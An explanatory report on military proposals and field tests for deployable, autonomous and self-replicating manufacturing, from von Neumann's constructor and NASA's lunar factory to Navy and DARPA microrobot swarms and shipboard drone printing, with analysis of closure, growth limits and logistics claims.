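# Military use of self-replicating and in-situ manufacturing: proposals, field tests and safety questions

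## What counts as in-situ, autonomous and self-replicating manufacturing?

In-situ manufacturing means making goods at or near the place where people will use them, from materials they bring or find there. Armed forces are interested in it because nobody has to deliver parts under fire if a ship or forward base can make them. Soldiers already print drone frames in base workshops, and a few military production lines fit inside shipping containers. Self-replicating factories, which would build working copies of themselves from only materials and energy, do not exist. Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Ottawa who is trying to develop one, writes that engineers have not yet achieved self-replication, which he calls the hallmark of life.

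### Five levels

Several kinds of production system lie between the printer in a workshop and the factory that copies itself.

1. A workshop with printers. Soldiers of the US Army's 1st Cavalry Division can print a drone frame within seven hours from nylon filament mixed with carbon fibre, and then need another half hour to fit batteries and sensors, according to Roaten, in *US Army innovation lab refining small UAS training*.
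2. A crewed production line in a container. This is the usual form of a deployable factory, one that a force can move to a ship, base or front. The American company Firestorm Labs put such a line aboard the assault ship USS Essex in 2026, and service members assembled the drones, as Ceder (2026), in *Firestorm Labs builds drones aboard USS Essex without shore resupply*, reports.
3. A factory that runs without people. Software and robots plan, make, inspect and assemble. The example here is a design on paper: the lunar factory in NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), during the phases in which it would turn out products and not copies of itself.
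4. An autoproductive system. It can make more machines of its own kind, but only with extensive outside assistance. The RepRap, a desktop 3D printer, comes close. It prints its own plastic parts but not its metal parts, motors or electronics, as Ellery, in *Space Exploration Through Self-Replication Technology Compensates for Discounting in Net Present Value*, points out.
5. A self-replicating system. It makes working copies of itself without outside help beyond materials and energy. Bacteria do this. No machine does.

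The distinction between autoproductive and self-replicating systems follows *Molecular Nanotechnology and National Security* (Vandermolen, 2006). The paper, by a US Navy officer, discusses molecular manufacturing, the hypothetical construction of products molecule by molecule with tiny programmable machines. Early proposals relied on free-floating "assemblers", each with its own control, propulsion, communications and navigation, which could copy themselves without direct help. Later proposals replaced them with "fabricators", which could build other fabricators but would need an external system to feed and direct them. The designers deliberately gave up the assembler's independence because fabricators looked simpler and less dangerous.

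Vandermolen's fabricators would depend on outside help, but they would still multiply exponentially as long as that help kept pace, since each new one would join in building the next.

The five levels combine how much human labour a factory needs with how much of itself it can make, so they do not form a strict order. A plant with no staff may be unable to make any of its own machines. The NASA team also noted that people might live inside a lunar factory and help it reproduce, or run it by remote control from Earth. Claims that a factory is autonomous therefore need separate evidence from claims that it copies itself.

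### What a 3D printer makes

Most of the military examples use additive manufacturing, or 3D printing, which builds an object layer by layer. UA.News' *3D Printing for Ukrainian Drones* (2026) describes the usual sequence. An engineer draws a digital model of the part, then software cuts the model into thin layers and generates instructions for the printer. In the most common method, fused deposition modelling, the printer melts a plastic filament and deposits it in these layers on a plate, where it cools into the finished part. A small component takes from tens of minutes to several hours. The model and the printer instructions make up the design file, and the filament is the feedstock.

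Unlike production in a conventional plant, the method doesn't require making a mould first. Changing a design only requires changing a file, which suits drones because their makers often rearrange the electronics, cameras and radios. The method works well for housings, mounts and protective covers, but less well for parts that must withstand high loads, high temperatures or long service.

A "3D-printed drone" is generally a printed body fitted with motors, batteries, chips and, if it is armed, explosives that come from elsewhere. For example, a printer can finish the whole airframe of the Army's two-pound SPARTA drone overnight, but soldiers mount the electronics separately in a large open bay, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Research Laboratory, Soldiers collaborate to experiment with 3D-printed drone*. *UAS Additive Strategies 2026* envisages drone kits that combine printed components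 with conventionally made ones, including motors.

There are a growing number of exceptions. Griessel (2026), in *The US Army Just Flew A Drone With A 3D-Printed Engine*, reports that the Army has flown a drone with a printed engine. During a Pacific exercise in June and July 2026, Army engineers and Marines used silver inks to repair drone electronics and print trial antennas. *DEVCOM Armaments Center Demonstrates Remote 3D Printing of Electronics at Valiant Shield* adds that several of the printers arrived damaged and personnel had to repair them first. The same article mentions two companies that are testing printed batteries for military drones. All this shortens the list of parts that a field factory must import, but the hardest item, microchips, remains on it because they are much harder to print than antennas.

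### Von Neumann's constructor

It was once an open question whether a machine could copy itself, even in principle. One objection was that a machine would need a description of itself to make the copy. But the description is part of the machine, so it must contain a description of the description, and so on without end.

The mathematician John von Neumann showed in the 1940s how to avoid the regress. His design has four parts: a stored description, a copier that duplicates it, a controller that interprets it, and a builder that does the physical work. Ellery matches each part to a counterpart in a living cell, with DNA as the stored description. The machine uses the description twice. First the controller follows it as instructions, directing the builder to make a new machine with an empty memory. Then the copier duplicates the description without interpreting it, so the description never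 has to describe itself. The parent places the duplicate in the new machine and switches the machine on.

Von Neumann imagined a physical self-replicating machine floating in a "sea" of spare parts. In NASA's account, the machine picks up a part, checks it against its tape, and throws it back if it is wrong or joins it to the parts already in place if it is right. He described this machine only informally. His rigorous version uses an unlimited grid of cells, each in one of 29 states, and he proved that a pattern on the grid can construct a duplicate of itself.

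Von Neumann's proof shows that self-replication is logically possible, but not how to engineer it. It assumes a sea of parts that contains exactly the components the machine needs. Von Neumann himself recognized that replication becomes trivial if the parts are complex enough. The NASA team's example was a robot that only had to insert a fuse into another, otherwise complete robot. Anyone who claims to have a self-replicating machine should therefore state what the machine received ready-made.

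### NASA's lunar factory

NASA made the first detailed attempt to do without the ready-made parts. In 1979 one of its working groups considered how to make a million tons of solar cells on the Moon, starting from 100 tons of machinery. The group estimated that an ordinary factory would need 6,000 years, and a factory that first copied itself less than 20. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, recount that the agency's head, Robert Frosch, pressed a 1980 summer study to take full self-replication seriously after the study's leaders had quietly decided to avoid the subject. Four participants, including Freitas, broke away to form a team on it.

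The team proposed to land a 100-tonne "seed". Mobile robots would level the ground, lay a platform and dig up lunar soil. A chemical plant would separate the soil into usable elements, a fabrication section would cast and laser-cut parts, and an assembly section would put them together, all under a canopy of solar cells. After a year of unpacking, the factory would make 100 tonnes of its own components per working year, enough for one copy. The team's growth table counts a working year as two calendar years. Ten working years after landing, there would be 512 factories. If all the factories instead cooperated on each new copy, there would be more than 12,000.

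The team called the design a proof of principle and its figures crude estimates, which ranged from 63 to 146 tonnes for the mass of the seed and from about 0.5 to 11.5 megawatts for the power supply. A staged programme was meant to narrow these ranges. Robot arms would first assemble more robot arms from finished modules, then from chips, motors and gears, and finally assemble the machines that make such parts. Frosch left with the change of administration in 1981, and NASA never funded the programme.

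### Closure

How close a design is to copying itself depends on its closure, which is the share of its own parts that a production system can make, measured by mass unless stated otherwise. The NASA team also considered closure of energy and information. A lunar factory that made all its own parts but took its instructions from controllers on Earth would lack closure of information.

Full closure is hard because filling one gap tends to open others. If a factory cannot make its own bearings, the designer adds a bearing machine, whose parts the factory must also make. According to the team, this process ends only if *m*, the average number of new parts the system needs to make each part, is less than one. Otherwise, the list of parts grows forever. With *m* at one half, for example, an initial 100 parts grow to a total of 200. *Are self replicating machines feasible* sets the strict requirement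 that the factory make every component of itself and every tool that makes those components.

To obtain the last few percent of the elements it needs, a lunar factory would have to process much more soil. The NASA team calculated that the factory could obtain over 90% of these elements, by mass, by processing between 2 and 14 kg of soil for each kilogram of product. Obtaining all of them would take 45 kg of soil for the team's own design, which used only 18 elements, and almost 3,000 kg for the mix of 84 elements that American industry consumed. The team therefore advised that it may be cheaper to import the remainder. Engineers call these imports "vitamin parts", and they include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

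Most later designs start with partial self-replication. Borgue and Hein (2020), in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, propose a spacecraft that could replicate an estimated 70% of its mass and would carry its microchips from Earth. *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017) proposes starting with a partial replicator and raising its closure, the share of itself it can make, step by step. The plan would require as little as 12 tonnes landed on the Moon over about 20 years, though these figures come from simple modelling. Measuring closure by mass makes all such designs seem closer to full self-replication than they are. Chips weigh very little, so a factory that can make 99% of its mass but no chips still cannot make a working copy of itself on its own.

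### Doubling time, and what imports do to it

The other quantity that matters is the doubling time, the time a growing stock of machines or weapons takes to double. If every factory copies itself and nothing gets in the way, the number of factories after time *t* is

N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/T)

where N0 is the number at the start and T is the doubling time. One factory with a doubling time of a year becomes 1,024 factories in ten years.

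Nobody has measured T for machines that build themselves. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a population of robots could double in months, because a robot working almost around the clock might pay for itself in under half a year. But this estimate is for the doubling of money, and it leaves out the time needed to build factories and assumes that someone can make the robots as fast as their owners can afford them. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) models robots that help to build robots as a separate, hypothetical source of growth whose strength has not yet been measured.

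The formula also assumes full closure. A 10-tonne factory with 70% closure, for example, needs 3 tonnes of imported parts for each copy (all numbers here are illustrative). If ships bring 30 tonnes of parts a year, the factories can make at most 10 copies a year in total, however many factories there are. In general, the limit is the yearly supply of imports divided by the imports each copy needs. At 95% closure, each copy needs only half a tonne, so the limit rises to 60 copies a year.

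The table starts from one factory, lets each factory copy itself once a year while imports last, and assumes that nobody stockpiles parts.

| Year | Factories, no import limit | 70% closure | 95% closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 32 | 26 | 32 |
| 6 | 64 | 36 | 64 |
| 7 | 128 | 46 | 124 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 76 | 304 |

The three cases look identical for the first four years, so an early run of doublings is poor evidence that doubling will continue. After that, growth that relies on imports is linear. Saving the unused parts from the early years would raise the year-ten figure for 70% closure from 76 to 101, which changes little. Higher closure makes the linear growth faster and delays its start. Doubling continues only with full closure or a supply of imports that itself grows exponentially, and a system that depends on imports stops copying itself if the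 shipments stop.

*Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) treats growth that depends on imported modules as a useful intermediate stage, provided that planners budget for the imports, because robots can install reactors and process equipment well before they can make the active components. Its growth model also allows for wear and for the share of output that goes back into new plant, both of which matter to an army. If one factory in ten wears out each year, ten new copies a year can sustain no more than 100 factories. A factory that could copy itself once a year, but spends nine tenths of its capacity on drones, adds only a tenth of a factory a year, which at that rate of wear is just enough to replace what wears out.

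## What did the US Navy and DARPA want from manufacturing swarms?

American defence agencies have funded research on miniature factories since at least 2005. This included factories small enough to carry to a remote place and swarms of tiny robots that would assemble parts too small for human hands. Journalists soon described these swarms as robots that would breed.

### Portable microfactories

In 2006 the US Navy asked small companies to design a "micro-factory" that could produce miniature parts far from any workshop. It made the request through the Small Business Technology Transfer (STTR) programme, which pays small firms to develop technology with a university or other research institute. Two Illinois companies proposed rather different plans.

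The US Navy's *Micro-factory for Miniaturization, Portability and Remote Production* (2006) summarises a proposal by Rockford Engineering Associates for a self-contained plant to machine block-shaped parts. Separate workstations would cut, measure, clean and deburr the parts, and users could add or rearrange stations to make something else. The plant would need no supporting services, which the company described as "diesel in and parts out", although somebody would also have to deliver metal stock and cutting tools. Rockford argued that the Navy would need such parts as it moved towards miniature weapons and unmanned vehicles, and warned that about 20 Japanese companies were already trying to commercialise the technology.

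According to a companion US Navy summary, Microlution, a Chicago firm, based its plan on an automated microfactory that its engineers had built at the University of Illinois in 2005 with a grant from the Army's Aviation and Missile Command. The prototype proved the main technologies but did not meet the Navy's requirements. Microlution still had to make the factory modular, portable and rugged, and find ways to inspect parts on the spot and assemble them automatically. It promised only top-level designs in the first phase, and in the second a system that the armed forces could deploy for rapid on-site production and that civilian firms could buy.

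Both companies were shrinking a machine shop. Rockford's plant would still have needed people to reconfigure it, while Microlution wanted software and machines to do more of the handling and assembly. Neither company listed its factory's own machine tools among the factory's intended products.

### The 2011 solicitation

Five years later the Navy tried a different approach, again within STTR. Its topic "Desktop Manufacturing with Micro-robot Swarm" asked for many small robots that would manufacture things together. On 14 March, Stevenson's *Wanted* (2011) alerted 3D-printing enthusiasts to the call. Companies had little time to respond. The US Navy's *Development of an EO/IR Common Aperture Modular Multifunction Sensor* (2011), a topic probably from the same round, accepted proposals only from 28 February to 30 March.

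The Navy wanted robots that could handle building blocks measured in microns (thousandths of a millimetre) or nanometres (thousandths of a micron). Each robot would repeat one job, often a very simple one, such as picking up and placing a component, dispensing a liquid, printing an ink, removing material or joining two pieces. The robots would move cooperatively within a workspace, and the designer would coordinate their actions to produce a finished object.

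The swarm was also supposed to synthesise materials and assemble components at the same time. Industry normally separates these steps, with one plant making the alloy or plastic and another cutting it and joining the pieces. A swarm that did both could vary the composition of an object from point to point, or embed a component in a material while other robots were still depositing it. This helps explain the products that interested the Navy, which included multi-functional, programmable, metamorphic, extreme, heterogeneous and synthetic materials. The Navy did not limit applicants to these examples.

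A single robot would be too slow to build even a very small part. A cubic millimetre holds a billion cubes that are one micron wide. At an illustrative speed of ten cubes per second, one robot would need more than three years to fill that volume, and a thousand robots would need 28 hours. With blocks ten microns wide, the thousand robots could fill a cubic millimetre in under two minutes, but a cubic centimetre would still take them 28 hours. Even a big swarm is therefore far better suited to small, valuable parts such as sensors than to drone bodies or pump housings, unless it works with much larger pieces.

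The Navy planned three phases. Companies would first prove the concept, then demonstrate complex fabrication by many robots in parallel, and finally turn the technology into a commercial product. Stevenson noted that applicants had to demonstrate the concept. None of the articles about the call names a company that won an award, so it is unclear whether anyone produced a demonstration with the Navy's money.

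### "Breeding robots"

The call became briefly famous when several outlets picked it up from Danger Room, a defence blog at *Wired*. Adam Rawnsley had suggested there that the swarm could be "the Easy-Bake Oven of the robot apocalypse", a reference to the toy oven. Vice's *The Easy-Bake Oven of the Robot Apocalypse* used his joke as its headline and asked about robots that can build more robots. Popular Science's *The Navy Wants a Swarm of Semi-Autonomous Breeding Robots* stated that the Navy wanted robots that can make, among other things, more robots. SlashGear's *Navy Proposal* said only that the swarm would "presumably" be able to do this.

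The Navy's text requested materials and components, not self-replication. The reporters inferred that a swarm able to manufacture complex objects could also manufacture robots, since robots are complex objects. But a swarm that can assemble some of a robot's components may be unable to make the rest, and the magnetic robots described below show how much the rest can include.

The idea of ship repair also came from the press. Popular Science imagined a crippled warship making critical parts for itself or its aircraft without waiting for a supply ship, and Van Camp, in *U.S. Navy to Ignite the Robot Apocalypse*, likewise thought the robots could repair damaged vessels. Repair is a sensible use for a field factory in general, but a strange one for robots that handle micron-sized blocks, given how long they would take to fill even a cubic centimetre. Van Camp also took the phrase "metamorphic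 materials" as a hint at robots that change shape, but it appears in the list of things for the swarm to make.

Ackerman replied in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that the robot uprising was fiction and that the real robots were more interesting. He considered the call very ambitious and thought even its first phase would take a lot of work. I think most engineers would have agreed with him on both points.

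Even so, he too wrote that the swarm's products might include other robots. He also concluded from the size of the building blocks that the robots would have to be "really, really small". This doesn't follow, because a machine can handle objects much smaller than itself. The best-developed robots of this kind are a few millimetres wide.

### How SRI's magnetic robots work

SRI International, a nonprofit research institute in Menlo Park, California, built those robots. The project dates to the 1990s, according to Hackaday's *Micro Robots Are Scary Awesome* (2014), and was not a response to the Navy's call. *Batch-Fabrication of Diamagnetically Levitated Microrobots*, by Velez, Pelrine and colleagues, explains how the robots work.

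Each robot is a flat magnet with a tool on top. The magnet's nine poles alternate between north and south in a three-by-three checkerboard. The simplest tool is a rod.

The robot floats above a sheet of pyrolytic graphite. Graphite is diamagnetic, so it weakly repels either pole of a magnet. If the magnet is strong enough for its weight, this repulsion lifts the robot a few tens of microns off the surface without using electricity.

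A grid of wires lies under the graphite. A computer sends currents through the wires, and the resulting magnetic fields push and pull on the robot's poles. The computer moves the robot across the surface by changing the currents in sequence, and it can also adjust the robot's height a little.

The robot therefore needs no battery, motor or processor. In Scientific American's *Tiny Toilers*, Ron Pelrine of SRI says the power supply, the sensors and most of the actuation are outside the robot. This keeps the robots simple enough to use in large numbers, but it makes the board more complicated, because the board must produce different fields in different places for the robots to do different things. A comparable university machine, described in Liu's *Magnetic Field Assisted Milli-scale Robotic Assembly Machine*, used a 16-by-16 array of electromagnets to move up to nine robots at once. Two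 of the robots picked up and placed two LEDs simultaneously.

### DARPA's money

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, supported SRI's robots through two programmes. Under the earlier one, Open Manufacturing, the project received an undisclosed sum and a new name, MicroFactory for Macro Products. The name reflects the aim of having very small robots build things of ordinary size. Hackaday wrote of thousands of robots working in parallel and compared them to the replicators from the television series *Stargate SG-1*. The demonstrated work was more modest; according to Scientific American, SRI's engineers had used the robots to build structures at small scales. Pelrine suggested that groups of them could assemble microelectromechanical chips or prototypes with embedded sensors.

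DARPA's later programme, Atoms to Product, sought processes for making objects large enough to use that keep the unusual and useful properties materials often have at the scale of nanometres. Assembly lets engineers combine almost any materials and components, but it is impractical at that scale. DARPA chose ten organisations, including SRI, to work on the problem (DARPA, 2015).

Most of the ten did not plan to use robots. Boston University was developing a way to spray atoms onto a surface with nanometre precision, for use in camouflage. The research company PARC wanted a printer that would use micrometre-sized particles as ink, and Harvard was making surgical tools by folding flat layers. Swarms were one of several candidates, and PARC's printer would have competed with them directly, since it was also meant to place huge numbers of tiny pieces at low cost.

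Zyvex Labs, a Texas company, was to make electronic, optical and mechanical components with atomic precision, and SRI's robots would assemble them into finished devices. DARPA's examples were sensors for detecting threats, quantum communication devices and atomic clocks the size of a grain of sand. Such devices would be valuable to a military force, but they are parts for other equipment, not weapons or robots.

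### The thousand-robot goal

SRI planned to demonstrate a factory with more than 1,000 robots working in parallel. Until then, people had made the robots by gluing small magnets together by hand. Each robot took nine magnets, so a thousand would have taken 9,000. SRI therefore gave a subcontract to the University of Florida, whose *Levitated Microfactories for High-speed Adaptive Microassembly* describes the task as mass-producing the robots. Work began in June 2015.

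The Florida engineers replaced the nine glued magnets with a single piece. They polished a sheet of neodymium magnet one centimetre square and magnetised all of it in one direction with a field of 7 tesla. They then clamped it between patterned steel masks and applied a weaker field in the opposite direction, which reversed the poles only where the masks directed it. Finally, they used a dicing saw to cut the sheet into nine bases, each 3 mm square.

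They produced two batches, 18 bases in all, and none could float unaided because the upward push was weaker than gravity. A base 0.4 mm thick weighs about 27 milligrams (assuming a typical density for this kind of magnet), so gravity pulls it down with roughly 265 micronewtons. Velez and colleagues measured an upward push of 227 micronewtons. Bases 0.28 mm thick did much worse, with a push of 64 micronewtons against a weight of about 185. The new magnets' fields were only about half as strong as those of the hand-assembled robots. Diamagnetic repulsion grows with the square of the field, so half the field gives about a quarter of the lift at the same height.

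The bases levitated when the engineers added an external magnetic field, and they could slide across SRI's board under computer control. The method worked for making magnets in batches, but by 2018 it had not yet produced a replacement for the hand-glued robots. At nine bases per batch, a thousand robots would also have required 112 batches for the bases alone, without tools.

There appears to be no published account of a thousand robots at work. DARPA lists its Atoms to Product programme as complete, but its description gives only the aims and no results. GlobalSpec's *Micro Robots Poised for Big Growth* reports that SRI's Annjoe Wong-Foy hoped to package the robots and sell them to universities and other laboratories. They would then have been research equipment rather than a factory aboard a ship.

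DARPA is still interested in making complex devices with less equipment, though without an obvious role for swarms. DARPA's *MTO Spark Tank Rethinking Microsystem Manufacturing* (2025) presents a vision of fully automated production in which 10 tools would do what now takes 1,000. It also proposes additive manufacturing of microsystems one voxel (the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel) at a time. A factory with fewer types of tool would be easier to move and would need to reproduce fewer types of machine to copy itself. DARPA's stated purpose is to change the economics of US manufacturing.

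### A robot that cannot leave its board

SRI's design has a useful safety property because its robots move only when currents flow through the board beneath them, so they cannot leave it. If the power is switched off, a robot stops travelling, although it may keep floating. Off the board, it cannot move itself, since it is only a small magnet with a rod attached. These limits do not depend on software working correctly. Vandermolen's fabricators would similarly depend on an external system.

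Such a swarm also could not easily expand the area it works in, because it would have to make more graphite, wiring and control electronics as well as more robots. Florida's engineers needed a 7-tesla field, steel masks, a dicing saw and several rounds of manual polishing just to make the magnets. A swarm that could place rods and LEDs would still need people for nearly all of its own construction.

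The same dependence rules out much of what the press imagined. Robots that cannot leave their board cannot crawl through a damaged ship to repair it, and a crew would have to carry the finished parts to where they are needed. To work away from the board, the robots would need their own power, sensing and propulsion, and adding these would remove the safety property.

The board also confines only the robots. It does not limit what they make, and someone can pick up a sensor or weapon component and carry it away. Whoever controls the computer decides what the swarm builds, so a swarm that cannot leave the board could still make dangerous things for anyone with access to it.

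## Why put factories on ships and in the field?

Military planners want deployable factories mainly because an enemy may attack the routes that supply their forces, a problem called contested logistics. Most of the factories they propose are crewed workshops in shipping containers, much cruder than SRI's magnetic robots.

Planners claim that a factory near the fighting would reduce the need for shipments, speed up repairs, let units change a design within days, and keep producing after an attack on a depot. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a factory that repairs trucks quickly may not reduce the tonnage that ships must deliver.

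### The planners' proposals

*Industrial Age Capacity at Information Age Speed* (May, 2019) made the most ambitious proposal. May, a US Air Force major, wanted to turn defence logistics from a system that manages supplies into a "deployable, war materiel producing system". He worried more about time than distance. In the Second World War, American industry needed about a year to tool up and another to produce, and May thought a war with a great power would not allow that much time. He cited an estimate by the analyst Mark Cancian that about nine months of intense fighting would reduce the US armed forces to something like those of a regional power.

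May proposed that the armed forces own general-purpose production equipment and make many of their weapons only when they needed them. Companies would compete to supply and update designs, much as software firms do, instead of selling a fixed number of aircraft. An unmanned aircraft built this way might have to last only 100 combat sorties. Each pilot would lead three of them, so a squadron of 20 pilots could fly 80 aircraft, counting their own. In peacetime, the government could lease out the equipment or use it for civil works.

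The plan relies on artificial intelligence and 3D printing maturing by 2040, and on robots that can run assembly lines. May conceded that engines and some electronics would probably still come from ordinary suppliers. He suggested designing vehicles to share these components, which would reduce the number of different parts needed from outside.

Eaton and Thomas (2025), in *Fabrication at the Tactical Edge*, propose a smaller system that could be ready sooner. They are Air Force officers at the agency that oversees US defence contracts, and their plan appeared in the military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*. Factories in containers would make drones weighing less than 50 pounds (23 kg) near the fighting. Larger plants in allied countries, partly staffed by local workers, would make bigger drones and undersea vehicles. Eaton and Thomas think a limited version could enter service within two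 years. One existing model is the Marine Corps' XFab, a 20-foot container with polymer and metal printers and tools for milling, drilling and grinding.

In *Forward Fabrication*, the US Army's paper on the subject, Captain Harden-Ploeger (2026) concentrates on repair. He argues that troops in Ukraine throw away repairable drones because they lack materials at the front, and he proposes mobile workshops, better training and machines that turn waste plastic into printer filament. Recycling comes closest to manufacturing from local materials. A photograph in the U.S. Army's *How 3D printing supports Army readiness, one layer at a time* shows soldiers already teaching it to other units at a base in Washington State in April 2026. Recycled plastic could replace some of the filament that a convoy carries, but not the motors or chips.

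Some military authors prefer to centralise production. In their Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Scaling Drone Manufacturing Through the Gigafactory Model*, Lund and Obeng (2025) examine a single large automated plant in the United States that would fabricate, assemble and test drones. Their reasons for favouring it are also the best objections to making drones in the field.

### What the Navy and Army have decided

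In March 2026 Admiral Daryl Caudle, the Chief of Naval Operations, announced a "containerized capability campaign plan". Standard containers would let existing ships carry weapons, drones or sensors without a long refit, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy CNO kicks off new ‘containerized capability campaign plan’* (2026). Caudle said he wanted to "containerize everything", but the reported announcement does not mention factories, and he gave no date for publishing the plan. The following month he said that advanced manufacturing and containerised capabilities would enable the future fleet, Davis reports in *Caudle*. Ceder connects the drone factory aboard USS Essex with the container plan. The connection is reasonable, since a standard container could hold a factory, but it does not show that the Navy has decided to put factories on its ships.

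In *On the Posture of the United States Navy*, Caudle (2026) told the Senate that the Navy's target of having 80% of its forces ready for a combat surge depends directly on the spare parts it has on hand. Congress had provided $2.1 billion for spares, and a shortage of civilian mariners had left 15 support ships tied up at the pier. These facts strengthen the case for making parts at sea, but the money is for buying spares, and the 3D printers that Caudle described for repair work would go to new centres ashore in Norfolk and San Diego.

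The U.S. Army already equips some units with a workshop that can 3D-print parts. *Transforming Advanced Manufacturing Within the Ordnance Corps* describes two expandable shelters with welding gear, a plasma cutter, a lathe, a mill and a polymer printer. The Army is working to add machines that build up metal parts from wire. Soldiers would print a rough shape and then machine it to size, so they could haul less metal stock. Trainees in the relevant trade received 18 hours of 3D printing instruction, and the Army plans to raise that to 64 by fiscal year 2027, according to 3D Printing Industry's *RIA-JMTC and U.S. Army Drive On-Demand Battlefield Repairs with 3D Printing*.

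The U.S. Army is turning to its arsenals and depots to produce drones in large numbers. The Army's *AMC delivers innovation for ready combat formations in 2025* says that Rock Island Arsenal in Illinois prepared to produce printed drones on a large scale, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Army Opens Depots To Drone Part Production To Fill Massive Demand* reports a wider effort in October 2026. That month the acting Army Secretary also promoted a website where buyers can order drones much as they would on Amazon (Nieberg, 2026, *In first public speech, acting Army Secretary promotes Amazon-like drone marketplace*). So the Army is putting workshops for spare parts in the field while it expands drone production at home.

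### Fewer shipments

Eaton and Thomas argue that a unit could make a thousand different parts from a handful of base materials. The unit would still need deliveries of those materials, but they are easier to stockpile than thousands of different spares.

A simplified example shows how large the benefit could be. Suppose a ship has 1,000 types of part, and each type fails independently at an average rate of 0.1 per cruise. If failures follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare random events, the chance of needing exactly *k* copies of a given part is

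P(k) = e^(−0.1) × 0.1^k / k!

If the ship carries one spare for each of the 1,000 part types, it runs short of any type that fails twice or more during a cruise. The chance of this is about 0.0047 for each type, so an average of 4.7 types still run short per cruise, while about 900 of the spares go unused.

With a printer, the ship only needs enough feedstock for the total number of failures. This total also follows a Poisson distribution, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. Feedstock for 125 parts is enough on more than 99% of cruises, if the ship can print every part and the parts are of similar size.

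| What the ship carries | Number of parts | Cruises without a shortage |
|---|---|---|
| One spare of each type | 1,000 | 1% |
| Two spares of each type | 2,000 | 86% |
| Three spares of each type | 3,000 | over 99% |
| Feedstock | enough for 125 | over 99% |

Carrying feedstock instead of spares has an advantage because a ship uses many different types of part. If the ship had 10,000 types that each failed a tenth as often, it would need the same amount of feedstock, but stocking one spare of each type would mean carrying 10,000 parts.

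These assumptions favor printing. If the printer could make only half of the types, the ship would have to carry the other 500 as finished spares, and if it carried one of each, it would still run short of 2.3 types on average. Having several feedstocks also weakens the effect. If ten materials each served a tenth of the demand, the ship would need enough feedstock for about 210 parts to be as well protected as before. Real failures are also uneven, so a ship can stock several copies of the few parts that fail often and use the printer for the many that rarely fail.

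The machines also add weight. If a factory in a container weighs 10 tonnes, an illustrative figure, it saves weight over carrying three spares of each type only if the average part weighs more than about 3.5 kg. Compared with one spare of each type, the threshold is 11.4 kg. A desktop printer weighs far less but makes fewer kinds of part. Relying on one machine is also risky, because if it breaks, the ship loses its supply of every part at once. A machine can break before work starts, as happened with the printers that arrived damaged at the Pacific exercise in 2026.

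The example also shows that printing does little to reduce the tonnage that ships deliver over time. The crew uses about 100 parts per cruise either way, so a supply ship must eventually replace either the parts or the feedstock for them. The printer reduces the stock on the shelf and the number of urgent deliveries of single parts. Ceder quotes the drone maker Firestorm Labs as saying that every part printed on the Essex is one that nobody has to fly or ship across contested waters. Somebody still has to deliver the filament, although it can travel earlier and with other cargo. A ship that recycled its own waste plastic would need less filament delivered.

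### Faster repair

The case for faster repair is stronger, because some military parts take months to arrive. The US Army has more than 34,000 overdue parts on back order, according to DVIDS, the Pentagon's media service. In October 2026 an Army colonel displayed a bolt for a remotely operated weapon turret that was on back order until February 2027. *US Army aspires to create Indo-Pacific manufacturing hub in Korea* (Seck, 2026) reports that soldiers in South Korea had made one for $1.27, saving more than $300. The $1.27 almost certainly excludes the soldiers' time. They cut the bolt from metal instead of printing it, so the example supports having a workshop nearby, with or without a printer.

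The most impressive figures for printing come from the Navy. Eaton and Thomas write that the Naval Air Systems Command, which buys and supports the Navy's aircraft, improved cost by 70% and schedule by 97% compared with traditional procurement. They take these numbers from a 2019 magazine article by Craig Collins and do not say how many parts the command compared or what it counted as a cost.

Harden-Ploeger writes that the Navy expects to cut contracting costs by up to 97.5%, fabrication costs by 30% and labour costs by 10%, but he cites no source. 3D Printing Industry's *Sustaining Autonomous Warfare* then repeated the figures as a Navy projection. The 97.5% figure for contracting costs may have the same origin as the 97% figure for waiting time, but neither article provides enough information to trace one to the other.

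Even if Harden-Ploeger's figures are right, the total saving could be much smaller than 97.5%. For example, a $1,000 part might include $200 for contracting, $500 for fabrication and $300 for labour. The Navy would save $195 on contracting, $150 on fabrication and $30 on labour, or 37.5% in total.

A 97% improvement in schedule would cut a 100-day wait to three days, which is believable for a part on back order. *SPEE3D Continues to Dominate in Metal AM Innovation*, which draws on the printer maker's own case study, reports that soldiers and engineers in Tennessee designed, printed, heat-treated and machined a lock handle for an armoured vehicle in under ten hours. But a spare already on the shelf takes minutes to fetch, so the ship in the example would repair most single failures faster with a full storeroom than with a printer.

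The printer also needs spare capacity. On a 180-day cruise, printing the 100 parts at ten hours each would keep one machine busy for 1,000 of its 4,320 hours, and a part would wait an average of about an hour and a half before printing starts. If each part took 40 hours, the machine would be busy 93% of the time, and under a steady load the average wait would climb towards ten days. A ship with large or complicated parts to print would need several machines, which would add weight.

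Someone must also confirm that a printed part is safe to use. The Army recently gave its Materiel Command the authority to certify such parts. DVIDS reports that the command qualified 61 parts in 57 days and was then given a target of 425 in 12 months. Many workshops can make a part once the command has qualified it, but a unit that needs an unapproved part may wait longer for approval than for the part to be printed.

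The Navy's 97% figure compares two ways of obtaining a part and doesn't isolate the benefit of making it on the ship. A depot in the United States could print the same part just as quickly and fly it out. A factory on the ship saves the delivery time, which matters most when aircraft cannot get through. In peacetime, when aircraft can get through, a few well-equipped regional workshops might provide most of the benefit. The Army's plan to supply troops across the Pacific from South Korea resembles this approach.

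### Designs changed in days

A unit with its own printers could adapt its drones to a new threat without waiting for a factory to retool. Eaton and Thomas contrast two American projects. The Army approved a requirement for small drones for its brigades in June 2023 and signed a contract in September 2024. The Air Force's Black Phoenix project used AI-assisted design and 3D printing to go from a requirement to a working drone within 24 hours in field conditions.

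The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Army, which was choosing a product to buy in quantity, while Black Phoenix only had to produce a first aircraft. Even so, 15 months is far too slow for the war in Ukraine. Eaton and Thomas write that Russian forces needed only four months to make Ukraine's Turkish-built TB2 drones obsolete as a frontline system. Ukrainian units then printed small plastic mechanisms that let commercial quadcopters drop munitions, and the soldiers who made these parts could test them themselves.

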